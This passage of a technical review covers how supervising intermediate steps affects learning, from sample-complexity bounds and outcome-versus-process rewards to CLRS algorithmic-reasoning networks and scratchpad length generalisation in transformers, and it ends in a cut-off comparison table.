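The results above mostly concern computing time. Joshi and colleagues also ask how many examples would be enough if computing time were unlimited. They measure the flexibility of a set of rules by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the rules can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For rules with VC dimension $D$ and chains of $T$ steps, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to

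$$D \cdot T \;\text{ with answers alone,} \qquad D \cdot \log T \;\text{ with visible steps.}$$

The difference comes from how much the learner knows about the inputs to each step. With the steps visible, $m$ examples provide $mT$ known inputs to the next-token rule, with their correct outputs. With answers alone, the text before the answer could be any of about $2^T$ strings per example, and the learner has to consider how each candidate rule would behave on all of them. The number of examples needed depends on the logarithm of the number of possible inputs, which grows in proportion to $T$ with answers alone but only as $\log T$ with the steps visible.

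These are upper bounds, and the gap can disappear. If the number of rules is finite, its logarithm gives a bound that doesn't depend on $T$ in either case. This is why 150 answers were enough for parity.

Hanneke and colleagues later removed the $\log T$ factor for any set of rules with finite VC dimension, so with visible steps the number of examples doesn't have to grow with the length of the chain, though the constant in their bound can be exponential in $D$ for some sets of rules. They also show that when the learner sees only answers, the number of examples needed can grow at almost any rate between constant and linear in $T$. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds a similar pattern when examples arrive one at a time and the learner tries to minimise its mistakes. If the learner sees only final tokens, the number of mistakes can grow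 with the length of the chain. Showing it every step removes this dependence for sets of rules that meet a stricter condition than finite VC dimension.

The savings depend on using the same rule at every step. Malach allows a different rule at each position, and Joshi and colleagues note that the number of examples must then grow in proportion to $T$ even with visible steps. A general algorithm also reuses one rule. Joshi and colleagues construct a set of next-token rules that can imitate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following a fixed table. The number of examples needed depends mainly on the size of this table, which corresponds to the program's length, and hardly at all on how long the program runs.

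This comes closer to learning a general algorithm than the circuit result does. A machine with $S$ internal states and three tape symbols has a table of $3S$ entries. If the learner is restricted to machines of this kind, traces that use every entry at least once determine what the machine does on inputs of every length. This result depends heavily on the restriction, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

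### When the steps are visible but unscored

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that, under standard assumptions about the data, reinforcement learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors. This seems to contradict the claim that steps can make an unlearnable task learnable. Jia and colleagues suggest that process supervision probably works better in practice because of shortcomings in current algorithms.

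The two sets of results compare different things. The learner that Jia and colleagues study sees every step of each attempt and lacks only a separate reward for each step. In hidden parity, it would see all 63 bits that a model wrote and whether the final answer was correct. In the work of Wies and colleagues and of Joshi and colleagues, a learner trained on answers sees no steps. Also, Jia and colleagues count the examples a learner needs, whereas the hardness results based on cryptography concern computing time.

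The guarantee also assumes good coverage, meaning that the attempts in the data include, often enough, the situations that a good solution would pass through. If a model writes each of the 62 intermediate parity bits at random, only about one attempt in $4.6 \times 10^{18}$ has them all correct, so the guarantee is of little use.

Jia and colleagues also show how to score steps from outcomes when a model can continue from any partial solution. If 60% of continuations from just before a step succeed and 30% of those from just after it succeed, the step has lowered the chance of success by 30 percentage points. They prove that this change, called the advantage, can serve as an optimal process reward.

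Emadi examines what happens as the chain gets longer. A mistake at step $t$ affects the final outcome less when later steps blur its effect. Let $\eta$ be the largest fraction of the difference between a good and a bad step that survives each later step, and let $\Delta^2$ be the size of the difference just after step $t$. In a chain of $H$ steps, telling the two cases apart with total error $\varepsilon$ from outcomes alone takes at least

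$$n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

attempts, as long as $\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2$ is at most 1. With $\eta = 0.9$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million attempts, outcomes can reveal mistakes up to about 110 steps before the end. With $\eta = 0.7$, the limit falls to about 32 steps. Step labels are most valuable beyond this point, which Emadi calls the critical horizon.

Suppose a model keeps a running parity and accidentally flips it with probability $p$ at each step, so that $\eta = (1-2p)^2$. If $p$ is 1%, judging a step 62 steps before the answer takes about 12 times as many attempts as judging the last step. If $p$ is 10%, it takes about a trillion times as many. If the later steps never contain a mistake, a single early error always reverses the answer, however long the chain is, so length alone doesn't make step labels necessary.

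Sampling several continuations from the same point helps only a little, because their outcomes tend to be correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of continuations provides no more information than 10 independent ones. Labelling some of the steps works better. If every step weakens the signal equally, evenly spaced labels are best, and the number needed grows as $H/\log H$, almost in proportion to the chain's length $H$.

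Emadi explains that this doesn't contradict Jia and colleagues because the required coverage gets exponentially worse as these chains grow. The proof applies only to tests that use just the outcomes, although the learner in this setting can also read the steps. A learner could estimate which late states usually lead to success, then work backwards to find which earlier steps lead to those states. If it can recognise when two pieces of text represent the same state, it might need far fewer attempts than the bound implies.

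### Where the correct steps come from

The theorems supporting trace supervision all assume that correct steps are available. Wies and colleagues take these steps from a circuit that already computes the function, and Joshi and colleagues take them from the rule the model is supposed to learn. Malach acknowledges that collecting long sequences of such steps "might be costly, or even impossible".

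Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number of intermediate labels could give a similar advantage. For parity, a single extra label giving the parity of half the secret subset would not be enough, because it would still leave about $10^{30}$ candidates for that half. The full tree makes the search easy, but a supervisor who calculates its labels has to know which positions to combine, which is the secret the model is trying to learn.

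## Networks trained on the execution traces of known algorithms

A program can generate any number of correct traces for a classical algorithm such as column addition or sorting. If supervising intermediate steps can teach networks general algorithms at all, it should work here. Some networks trained this way have been proven correct on every input, but others reproduce every step of their training traces and still fail on larger inputs.

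### Programs that call themselves

Reed and de Freitas used the Neural Programmer-Interpreter to add 3,000-digit numbers. It represents an algorithm as a set of small programs that call one another, all run by one recurrent network. At each step, the network receives a code for the current program, the program's arguments, and the symbols under a few pointers on the scratch pad. It outputs the next program to call, the arguments for that call, and the probability that the current program has finished. If this probability is above 0.5, control returns to the program that made the call.

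For 372 + 158, there are four pointers, one each for the two numbers, the carries and the answer. The trace begins like this:

- ADD, the main program, calls ADD1 to add the units.
- ADD1 writes 0 in the answer row and calls CARRY.
- CARRY moves the carry pointer one column left, writes a 1, and moves the pointer back.
- ADD calls LSHIFT, which moves all four pointers one column left.

ADD then repeats this for the tens and the hundreds. Every call in the trace is a training target.

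The traces may not fully explain the 3,000-digit result. Reed and de Freitas also trained an ordinary recurrent network on answers alone, with the numbers reversed and aligned so that it read one column at a time and wrote that column's digit immediately. With twice as many examples, it stayed correct up to just over 2,000 digits. Another version, which read all the columns before writing the answer, barely got past five digits even with far more data. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having to look at only one column at a time, which the pointers also make possible.

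Bubble sort was harder. It sweeps through a list repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order. Reed and de Freitas trained on 1,216 traces of lists with 2 to 20 digits, and the network sorted lists of up to about 60 digits. On longer lists, its sweeps took the wrong number of steps.

Cai, Shin and Song (2017) suggested in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion* that such networks learn to depend on irrelevant features of the training examples, such as their length. This is possible because the hidden state, a recurrent network's memory, can retain information from every column so far as ADD loops over them.

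They fixed this by rewriting the traces so that ADD handles one column, shifts the pointers, and then calls ADD again for the rest of the sum. The Neural Programmer-Interpreter sets its hidden state to zero at the start of every call, so the new call to ADD has no information about the finished columns except what is on the scratch pad.

The table shows the percentage of 30 random problems that each version solved.

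| Task and training traces | Test size | With loops | With recursion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubble sort, 100 traces, up to 2 items | 3 items | 6.7 | 100 |
| Bubble sort, 100 traces, up to 2 items | 20 items | 0 | 100 |
| Quicksort, 4 traces, 5 items | 7 items | 100 | 100 |
| Quicksort, 4 traces, 5 items | 20 items | 30 | 100 |
| Topological sort, 1 trace, 5 nodes | 5 nodes | 6.7 | 100 |
| Topological sort, 1 trace, 5 nodes | 70 nodes | 0 | 100 |

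Topological sort puts a set of tasks in order so that each one comes after the tasks it depends on. Here the two kinds of trace contained the same sequence of pointer moves and writes. They differed only in where one program called another, which determined when the hidden state reset to zero. Training on one kind led to a general procedure, while training on the other led to almost nothing.

Making only the outermost of bubble sort's three loops recursive was not enough. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the network correctly sorted 23% of three-item lists and no lists of eight or more items.

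### Why a finite check was enough

For addition, both versions were correct at every length tested, up to 5,000 digits. Only the recursive version came with a proof. Let $P$ be the correct program and $M$ the trained network. During one call, the network receives a sequence of observations, and $V$ is the set of all such sequences that can occur when $P$ runs on any valid input. Cai and colleagues checked that

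$$M(i) = P(i) \quad \text{for every } i \in V,$$

where each side is the next output after the observations $i$. If this holds, the network's first step on any input is the same as the program's. The scratch pad then has the same contents, so the next observation is again one that the program could have met, and the argument repeats until the program ends. Wies and colleagues used similar reasoning to bound the errors in a rollout. Here the error per step is exactly zero, so a longer trace doesn't weaken the guarantee.

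The check is possible only if $V$ is finite. With loops, ADD's sequence of observations grows with the length of the sum, reaching thousands for a thousand-digit sum, and has no maximum length. With recursion, each call to ADD takes the same few steps and involves only two neighbouring columns. The four digits in those columns and a possible carry from the right allow 20,000 combinations, and the full set of test sums for addition contained 20,181. For topological sort, 73 graphs covered every case, and for quicksort, a single list of ten digits was enough. The trained networks matched the correct trace on all of these inputs, although the adder had trained on only 200 sums of up to three digits.

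Barman and colleagues concluded that no score on a finite benchmark can establish that a model has learned a rule. The proof for the recursive adder avoids this limit because it also uses a fact about how the network works. An adder could drop carries from the sixtieth column on only if something in its input or internal state indicated that it had reached that column. Nothing does in the recursive adder, because the reset erases any count of earlier columns and the pointers supply only the symbols beneath them.

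The method requires someone to work out $V$ correctly, and small changes to the traces can make this much harder. Cai and colleagues gave up on an earlier version of quicksort for this reason, even though it generalised just as well in tests. For the bubble sort proof, they gave the network the result of each comparison instead of the two digits. They also note that with images or speech as input, the number of cases could be infinite.

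### Insertion sort in the CLRS benchmark

*Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2021), which set out the aims of that research area, notes that ordinary programs come with guarantees that networks typically lack. A sorting program, for example, always returns a sorted list when given a valid one. Combining networks with algorithms is attractive because a network could then run a classical algorithm on raw data that the algorithm can't take as input.

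*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) gave researchers a common test, with traces for 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. Networks train on 1,000 traces per algorithm with inputs of 16 items, and are tested on inputs of 64 items.

Insertion sort, one of the 30, takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. In the benchmark, each item has a pointer to the item before it, and the first item points to itself. To sort 5, 2, 4, 3, 1, the algorithm changes these pointers:

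| Item inserted | List afterwards | Pointers that change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 5, 4, 3, 1 | 2→2, 5→2, 4→5 |
| 4 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 | 4→2, 5→4, 3→5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 3→2, 4→3, 1→5 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1→1, 2→1 |

The hints for each step are the pointers, a marker on the item being inserted, and a marker on the slot where it belongs. The benchmark's standard network handles the third row as follows.

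The network **encodes** the current state as one vector, or list of numbers, per item. The vector for item 3 combines the item's value, its original position, its pointer to 5, and the marker showing that it is next.

**Update.** Every item sends a message to every other item, and each one combines the messages it receives with its own vector. If $h_i$ is the vector of item $i$, a simplified form of the update is

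$$m_i = \max_j f_m(h_i, h_j), \qquad h_i' = f_r(h_i, m_i),$$

where $f_m$ and $f_r$ are small networks with learned weights and the maximum is taken separately for each number in the vector. The same weights serve every item and every step, so the network can run on a list of any length. Item 3 can compare itself with 2, 4 and 5 at once. The textbook algorithm moves it left one place at a time, and the benchmark compresses all of those moves into one step.

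**Decode.** Another part of the network predicts the next hints from the new vectors. Here it should predict 3→2, 4→3 and 1→5, with the other pointers unchanged. The loss penalises wrong hints at every step and wrong pointers in the final answer.

The network's predicted hints become part of its input at the next step. During training, the correct hints replace them half the time, a compromise between teacher forcing and a rollout.

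The vectors also carry over from one step to the next, so information can pass through the whole run without appearing in a hint.

In 2022, one standard network predicted 96.74% of the final pointers correctly for insertion sort on 16 items, but only 19.81% on 64. Its average over all 30 algorithms fell from 96.63% to 51.02% on the larger inputs. Later designs score much higher. *Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) raised the average on larger inputs from 83.63% to 88.41% by also training the network to reconstruct the current state from its encoded vectors. An average of 88% still means the networks haven't learned a general algorithm for many of the tasks, even with the correct steps as training targets.

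### Making each step depend only on what matters

A single step of an algorithm usually uses only a small part of its input. When bubble sort starts on 2, 1, 3, it compares 2 with 1 and swaps them. It does the same on 2, 1, 5, 3, because the first step doesn't use the 5. On 2, 5, 1, 3, it compares 2 with 5 instead and leaves them in place.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation* (2023), Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues used this observation to change what networks learn from hints. In earlier work, hints had made networks follow the trace more closely but had improved their final answers less. The researchers suspect this is because the networks received the original input again at every step, which already helped a great deal.

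Their method, Hint-ReLIC, divides the state at step $t$ into a part $X_t^s$ that determines the next step and a part $X_t^c$ that doesn't. Changing the irrelevant part should have no effect on the next hint $Y_{t+1}$:

$$P\big(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s,\ X_t^c = x\big) = P\big(Y_{t+1} \mid X_t^s,\ X_t^c = x'\big) \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

The network receives the whole state, but nothing marks which parts determine the current step. For each training example, a program therefore creates a larger input that leaves this step unchanged. With bubble sort, for instance, it can add items to the end of the list. An extra loss term trains the network to represent the step the same way on both inputs. This improved scores on larger inputs by up to a factor of three.

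The extra term encourages independence from irrelevant items but doesn't enforce it. Using the term also requires more knowledge of the algorithm than the traces contain, since someone has to work out which added items leave a step unchanged.

In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) design the network so that after every step, each part of its state must be one of a finite set of predefined states. Numerical values such as edge lengths are handled separately. They supervise the transitions between states during training. Their networks got perfect test scores on several algorithms, whether each network learned one task or several. The design also let them prove that the learned algorithms are correct for any test data.

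Using a finite set of states has a similar effect to the reset in the recursive networks. If a vector can take any value, a small error at one step carries over to the next and can grow over a long run. Rounding the vector to the nearest permitted state removes small errors. It also prevents the network from carrying forward information that the states cannot represent, such as a rough count of steps.

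### A list that is sorted too early

Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, examined the intermediate steps of the standard CLRS network. They trained the official version on insertion sort with 16 items and recorded the loss on the final answer separately from the loss on the hints. Over 1,000 updates, the answer loss fell quickly while the hint loss hardly changed. Veličković and colleagues trained for 10,000 updates, so the hint loss might fall with longer training.

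Normally, the network decodes its answer only after the last step. Mylonas and Spyropoulos ran it on 64 lists and applied the same decoder to the vectors after every step. The table shows how many lists were already fully sorted.

| Step | Lists already sorted in the network's vectors | Lists that insertion sort has finished |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 32 | 0 |
| 10 | 52 | 0 |
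| 14 | – | 5 |
| 15 | – | 64 |

Insertion sort can't finish this early, because after four steps it hasn't yet processed most of the items, so the network must be sorting in some other way. It may use the connections between all the items. In a sorted list, each item comes right after the largest item smaller than it. Because each item receives messages from all the others, the network could in principle identify that preceding item in a single update.

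A network that did this reliably would have learned a general algorithm for sorting, though not insertion sort. So early answers alone are not evidence of a shortcut that fails on some inputs. The low scores of standard networks on 64 items are better evidence of one. Mylonas and Spyropoulos also point out that they used the decoder at steps where it doesn't normally operate, and that an early answer doesn't show which other procedure the network uses.

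They then built a network that can hardly do anything except insertion sort. It arranges the items in a chain, where each exchanges messages only with its neighbours, and gives every item one of six states. Suppose the list is 2, 4, 6, 3, 7 and the network is inserting the 3. One state marks the 3 and another marks the 6 to its left. The network receives the result of the comparison, 6 > 3, and has to learn to swap the two items and move both markers one place left. It then swaps 3 with 4, receives the result that 2 is not greater than 3, and should move on to the 7.

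After training on lists of 16 items, the network correctly sorted every test list of 16, 64 and 128 items, and every intermediate state was correct. This is strong evidence, but not proof, that it can sort lists of any length.

The hard part was stopping the inner loop. When the comparison between 2 and 3 ends the loop, the 7 has to become the next item to insert, but that comparison can take place far from the 7 in the chain. The network therefore has an extra node that collects information from every pair of neighbours and broadcasts a summary to all the items. In principle, supervising the items' states and values should be enough to teach this node what to broadcast, because a wrong broadcast produces wrong states.

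In practice, the network then sorted none of the lists, even at 16 items. It succeeded only when Mylonas and Spyropoulos added a separate target for the extra node, indicating at each step whether the inner loop continues or ends. The trace already implied this bit, and the network had all the information needed to compute it, but the network didn't learn to do so through gradient descent without a direct target.

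The extra node may also be less reliable on much longer lists. It takes a weighted average over all the pairs, and the irrelevant pairs never get a weight of exactly zero. Their combined weight grows with the length of the list and could eventually exceed the weight of the pair that matters.

### When every training hint is right

The insertion-sort network made little use of its hints. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studies networks that matched all of their hints but still failed.

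The task was breadth-first search, which explores a graph outward from a source node. After one step it has reached the source's neighbours, after two steps their neighbours, and so on. The hint at each step is the set of nodes reached so far. A node is in that set if it or any of its neighbours had been reached by the previous step. Breadth-first search looked like one of the easiest tasks in CLRS, where a standard network had scored 99.89% on graphs of 64 nodes.

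Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi trained 23 copies of their main network on 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. The networks worked from their own predicted hints during training, so teacher forcing could not cause problems at test time.

The hardest test graphs were long chains of cliques, which are groups of nodes that are all connected to one another. Each clique had 16 nodes, and two edges joined it to the next. On chains of 32 and 64 cliques, 17 of the networks were perfect and six failed. All six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs.

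The failures were sudden. On a graph of 64 cliques, one network was exactly right for 15 steps, started marking nodes as reached too early at step 16, and had marked every node by step 17, though the search should have taken dozens more steps. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi call this a premature flood.

The six networks flooded only when the graph was both deep and dense. All 23 networks were perfect on sparse mazes, including some where the search takes around 400 steps, although no training graph was more than eight steps deep. The six also stayed correct on equally long chains made of cliques of 4 or 8 nodes.

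The cause was an input that breadth-first search doesn't need, each node's degree (its number of neighbours) divided by 8. This value was below 1.4 for 99% of the nodes in training, but it is about 1.9 or higher for every node in a chain of 16-node cliques. High values gradually pushed the hidden state into the region that the network decodes as "reached", so the network marked nodes as reached when the search had not come near them.

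Several experiments support this explanation. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi set the degree input to the same value at every node, the networks flooded sooner at higher values. One network flooded after 48 steps with the value at 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9, and after 2 steps at 3.0. At 1.9, all six networks flooded even on a sparse maze.

They also tested whether the hidden state was only counting steps and triggering the flood at a certain number. The network in the last example normally flooded at step 16 on the cliques. They held its degree input at a typical value for the first 32 steps and then restored the true value. If the state were only counting, the flood should come at step 33, as soon as the true input returned. If only high inputs moved the state, the flood should come 32 steps late, at step 48. It came at step 40. None of the six networks behaved like a counter. Three behaved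 almost entirely as if only high inputs moved the state, and the other three, including this one, were in between.

The training hints could not prevent this drift, because most searches ended within a few steps. Only 156 of the 61,200 training nodes were first reached after step five. Almost every later hint marked the whole graph as reached, so a hidden state that drifted toward "reached" matched the hints as well as one that did not change.

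The table shows how several changes affected the number of networks that failed on the chains of cliques.

| Change | Networks that failed, out of 23 |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Hold the degree input at 1.0 during testing | 0 |
| Train without the degree input | 0 |
| Add 200 dense graphs to the training set | 0 |
| Reset the hidden state every four steps during testing | 1 |
| Stop gradients from passing between steps in training | 0 |
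| Train without the degree input, and add up neighbours' vectors instead of averaging them | 15 |

The first two zeros confirm that the degree input caused the failures in this network. Adding dense graphs worked even though they made up only about 3% of the training set. The result for stopping gradients is weaker. With 23 networks, the difference between six failures and none is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and these networks also flooded when the degree input was high enough.

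The last row shows that removing one troublesome input doesn't always solve the problem. A sum over neighbours grows with their number, so it restores much of the same information about degree. Some of these networks flooded, while others stalled, marking nodes too late or never.

Some of the benchmark's own networks, which have no degree input and don't use sums, flood for a different reason that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi did not identify. Among those that fitted the hints well, three of seven with one design and one of ten with another flooded from nearly the same step on mazes as on cliques. One of them also failed on 199 of 200 graphs from the benchmark's largest test set, starting at step 18 or 19. Most of the benchmark's test graphs are too shallow for a search to last that long, so the problem would not have shown up in the usual scores.

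### Matching the steps and following them

These results separate three achievements that are easy to confuse. Let $s_t$ be the algorithm's state after $t$ steps and $F$ its single-step rule, so $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. Let $\hat{s}_t$ be the network's prediction of $s_t$.

A network *matches* the steps if $\hat{s}_t = s_t$ throughout its training examples, which is all that the hint loss measures. It *follows* them if it computes each state from the one before, so that $\hat{s}_{t+1} = F(\hat{s}_t)$. Replacing the state halfway through a run with another valid state would show the difference. A network that follows the steps would continue from the new state, while one that only matches them might continue with the original problem. A network follows the steps *on unfamiliar inputs* if the second equation holds for every valid state, however large or unusual the input.

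The standard insertion-sort network sorted many lists correctly without matching the algorithm's steps. Some of the transformers that Liu and colleagues trained on automata matched every state, but they computed the states in parallel instead of following the steps. The flooding networks came closer to learning the algorithm. They were correct on mazes about fifty times as deep as any training graph, and resetting their hidden state never shortened the distance over which they stayed correct, so they must have been applying something close to the right rule. They failed when an unusual input moved the hidden state.

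Each achievement needs different evidence. Accuracy on hints is enough to show that a network matches them. Showing that it follows the steps requires an intervention, such as resetting or replacing its state, or decoding its answer early. Longer examples are a useful test of whether it handles unfamiliar inputs, but they can miss a failure that depends on a second property, as happened with the mazes. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi recommend testing on graphs that are both deep and dense, and checking whether any input or sum goes outside its usual range in training.

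Only a proof can show that a network is correct on every input. The two designs here that come with a proof, the recursive networks and the discrete ones, both limit what can pass from one step to the next. Whoever chooses those limits has to know what each step needs as well as what it produces. Designing hints also takes human effort, and *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023) responds by training similar networks without them.

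## Language models taught to write out each step

Networks built for the CLRS benchmark need a separate output for each kind of hint. A language model can instead write an algorithm's steps as ordinary text, in a scratchpad before its answer. The model's accuracy on longer inputs depends heavily on how the steps are laid out and how the model tracks its position in them.

### How a scratchpad changes the task

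In the addition format that Nye and colleagues used, the scratchpad for 372 + 158 has four main lines:

- 3 7 2 + 1 5 8 , C: 0
- 3 7 + 1 5 , 0 C: 1
- 3 + 1 , 3 0 C: 1
- , 5 3 0 C: 0

The digits after the comma are the part of the answer found so far, and the digit after "C" is the carry. To write a new line, the model removes the last digit of each number, adds these two digits and the carry, and copies the rest.

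Without the scratchpad, the first token of the answer is the 5 in 530, which depends on all six digits of the question. With the scratchpad, the new 3 in the third line depends only on the 7, the 5 and the carry in the line above, and most other tokens are copies. The model also runs once for every token, so longer sums get more computation. Because each state consists of discrete tokens, small numerical errors don't build up. Rounding had the same effect in Rodionov and Prokhorenkova's networks.

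The values in the steps matter more than the wording. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that keeping only the number and symbol tokens had little effect on performance. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that the tokens carry the state of a computation from one run of the network to the next, and that this state need not match the tokens' meaning in English.

Nye and colleagues also tried scratchpads on harder tasks. After fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), accuracy at evaluating polynomials was 50.7% with steps and 31.8% without. For short synthetic Python programs, the scratchpad held a trace, which listed each executed line and the variables' values after it, and accuracy rose from 20% to 41.5%. But with only 374 training problems written by people, the model did worse with traces (5%) than without them (10%).

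### Which tasks resist learning without steps

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, proposed a measure of which tasks a transformer can start to learn from answers alone. They call it globality. It is the smallest number of input tokens that, together with a count of how often each token occurs, give useful information about the answer. Formally, it is the size of the smallest set of positions $S$ for which

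$$I\big(X[S],\, \hat{P}_X;\; Y\big) \ge n^{-c} \quad \text{for some constant } c.$$

Here $n$ is the length of the input $X$, $X[S]$ contains the tokens at the chosen positions, $\hat{P}_X$ contains the token counts, and $Y$ is the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which is zero when the answer is independent of the tokens and counts.

For the parity of the bits at 64 secret positions out of 128, the globality is 64, because any 63 of those bits give no information about the parity. If the model writes the running parity after each secret bit, each new parity depends on two earlier tokens, so the globality falls to 2.

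The main example is a set of $2n$ points joined into one loop or into two loops of $n$ points each. The input lists the connections in no useful order, and the model has to tell whether two given points are in the same loop. Any $n-1$ connections look the same in both cases, so the globality is at least $n$. A transformer with 10 million parameters could not learn the task in 100,000 updates once $n$ reached 7, although an ordinary program can solve it by following the connections.

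Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a transformer trained from scratch can efficiently learn to do better than guessing on a task if and only if the task's globality stays constant as the input grows. They proved the "only if" part for one variant of the loop task, under technical assumptions. A similar proof covers a model that can write intermediate text but has no targets for it. So room to write intermediate text is not enough in this setting, at least for a model that starts from random weights. When the targets included each point along the loop in order, the globality fell to 3 and the model learned the task easily.

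### Scratchpads that failed on longer inputs

Low globality makes the steps learnable, but it doesn't guarantee length generalisation. Abbe and colleagues trained a model with this scratchpad on inputs with 24 points and searches that took 6 steps. They then tested it on inputs with the same number of points and connections, but with searches that took 12 steps. The model was perfectly accurate on the training distribution but failed on the longer searches.

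Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, had found the same problem with Google's LaMDA models. One task was to compute the parity of a whole string. For the input 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, the scratchpad contained the running parity after each bit, 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0. They trained the models on strings of up to about 20 bits and tested them on strings of up to 40. Accuracy fell sharply on strings longer than those used in training, much as it did without a scratchpad.

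On longer strings, the model made mistakes even before the twentieth step, including on early steps it had handled correctly on short strings. The format helps explain this, because nothing in the text labels the input bits. To write the fifth running parity, the model has to find the fifth bit, and the distance between that bit and its step grows with the length of the string. A longer string therefore requires the model to look further back than it did in training.

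Anil and colleagues tested this explanation by adding padding so that the total length and the distances stayed the same. The padding helped, but large failures remained. They concluded that the main cause was distraction by irrelevant parts of the input.

Prompting worked better than fine-tuning on one task, parity. The researchers rewrote it as a story about people who do or don't flip a coin, and showed a 128-billion-parameter model a few short worked examples without training it further. The model then wrote solutions of up to 20 steps with accuracy well above chance. Each flip had a number and a person's name, which the model repeated in the matching step. These labels may have helped it find the right flip, though the larger model and the more natural wording could also have contributed.

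### Hiding all but the latest state

A model often needs only the question and the current state to follow an algorithm's steps, but an ordinary scratchpad also lets it use every earlier state and the number of states so far. The inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues hides this extra information. A separator marks the end of each state. While writing the next state, the model can attend only to the question and the latest state, and the position labels restart as if no other states existed. The fiftieth step therefore has the same form as the second. Cai and colleagues did something similar by resetting a recurrent network's memory at every call.

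In the loop task, each state is the current point. With this change, a model trained on 6-step searches could also do 12-step searches. For parity, models trained on up to 30 bits generalised to 50 or 55 bits, depending on the random seed.

Addition also improved, but only with unusual input formats. With random spaces between the digits of the question, the model generalized from 10 digits in training to 18 in testing. The spaces put digits from short sums in positions that normally occur only in longer ones. With a second format, which inserts random tokens into the question and shifts the numbers at each step, the model generalized from 4 digits to 26.

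### Copying the state with one small change

Hou, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs*, looked for a format that would suit any algorithm. A Turing machine changes at most one cell of its tape at each step, so the new tape is a copy of the old one with one small change. A Turing Program writes out every version of the tape in turn, so the model mostly has to copy text. For 372 + 158, their compact format gives:

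| Text | What changes |
|---|---|
| 372+158 | The question |
| 37c+15i (1,0) | 2 + 8 = 10, so the carry is 1 and the answer so far is 0 |
| 3h+1f (1,30) | 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so the carry is 1 and the answer so far is 30 |
| d+b (0,530) | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the carry is 0 and the answer so far is 530 |
| 530 | The answer |

The letters *a* to *j* stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column that the model is adding. In the next line, the model deletes the marked digits and marks the next column.

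Hou and colleagues combined this format with a position scheme called Hard-ALiBi. Some of the model's attention heads, which retrieve information from earlier tokens, can use only the few most recent tokens, while the rest can use all the text in the model's window but have no position labels. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the model got 98% of 100-digit sums exactly right. The format is close to the one Nye and colleagues used, so much of the improvement probably comes from the position scheme.

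The model's window also holds only 500 tokens. At 100 digits, a line has at most about 200 tokens, so the question soon falls outside the window and the model continues from the last few lines. This resembles the inductive scratchpad, and it works because each line contains all the information required to write the next one.

The same approach worked for multiplying by a three-digit number, with 97% accuracy at 100 digits. It also worked for stochastic gradient descent, where the model fitted a simple equation to a list of data points. After training on lists of up to 50 points, the model was about 95% accurate on lists of 80, allowing for small rounding errors. For ten randomly generated Turing machines, the model predicted single steps almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training. Hou and colleagues did not test whether it could run these machines for many steps.

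Repeated text is a weak point for copying. In the theoretical construction behind the method, a transformer copies by searching for an earlier occurrence of the last $n$ tokens and writing the token that came next. If the same $n$ tokens occur in two places, the search is ambiguous. Random digits, like those in the tests, rarely contain long repeats, but a number such as 7,000,000,000 does. Results at greater lengths also varied considerably between random seeds.

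### How far length generalisation reaches

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, explain why this problem persists. A transformer that writes out steps can in principle carry out any computation. But they proved that, with a fixed vocabulary and standard position labels, written steps guarantee length generalisation only for problems in a class called TC⁰, which already contains everything an ordinary transformer can compute without writing steps. The result applies to the idealised learner that Huang, Yang and colleagues defined, so ordinary training might sometimes do better.

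They also found a format that removes the limit by giving every cell of the tape its own label, called a signpost, and recording only changes in value. Suppose cell 7 starts at 0 and the trace later contains three changes from 0 to 1 and two from 1 to 0. The cell must now contain 1. The model can work this out by counting the changes, without finding the most recent one, which is hard for transformers to do reliably at new lengths. The trace also grows only in proportion to the running time, because the model doesn't copy the whole tape at every step. However, longer inputs need more signposts, so the vocabulary has to grow.

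Parity shows how much the format can matter. For 1101, the value-change trace reads "even, odd, even, odd", with one word at the start and another for each 1 in the input. The model only has to alternate between the two words until it has written one more word than there are 1s, so it never has to find a particular bit. Models trained with this format on inputs of up to 30 bits stayed accurate up to 60 bits, while models trained with the usual running parity did not.

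The table compares the formats on their longest successful tests.

| Source | Task | Longest in training | Longest successful test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | Parity | 30 bits | 50–55 bits |
| Abbe and colleagues | Addition, random spaces | 10 digits | 18 digits |
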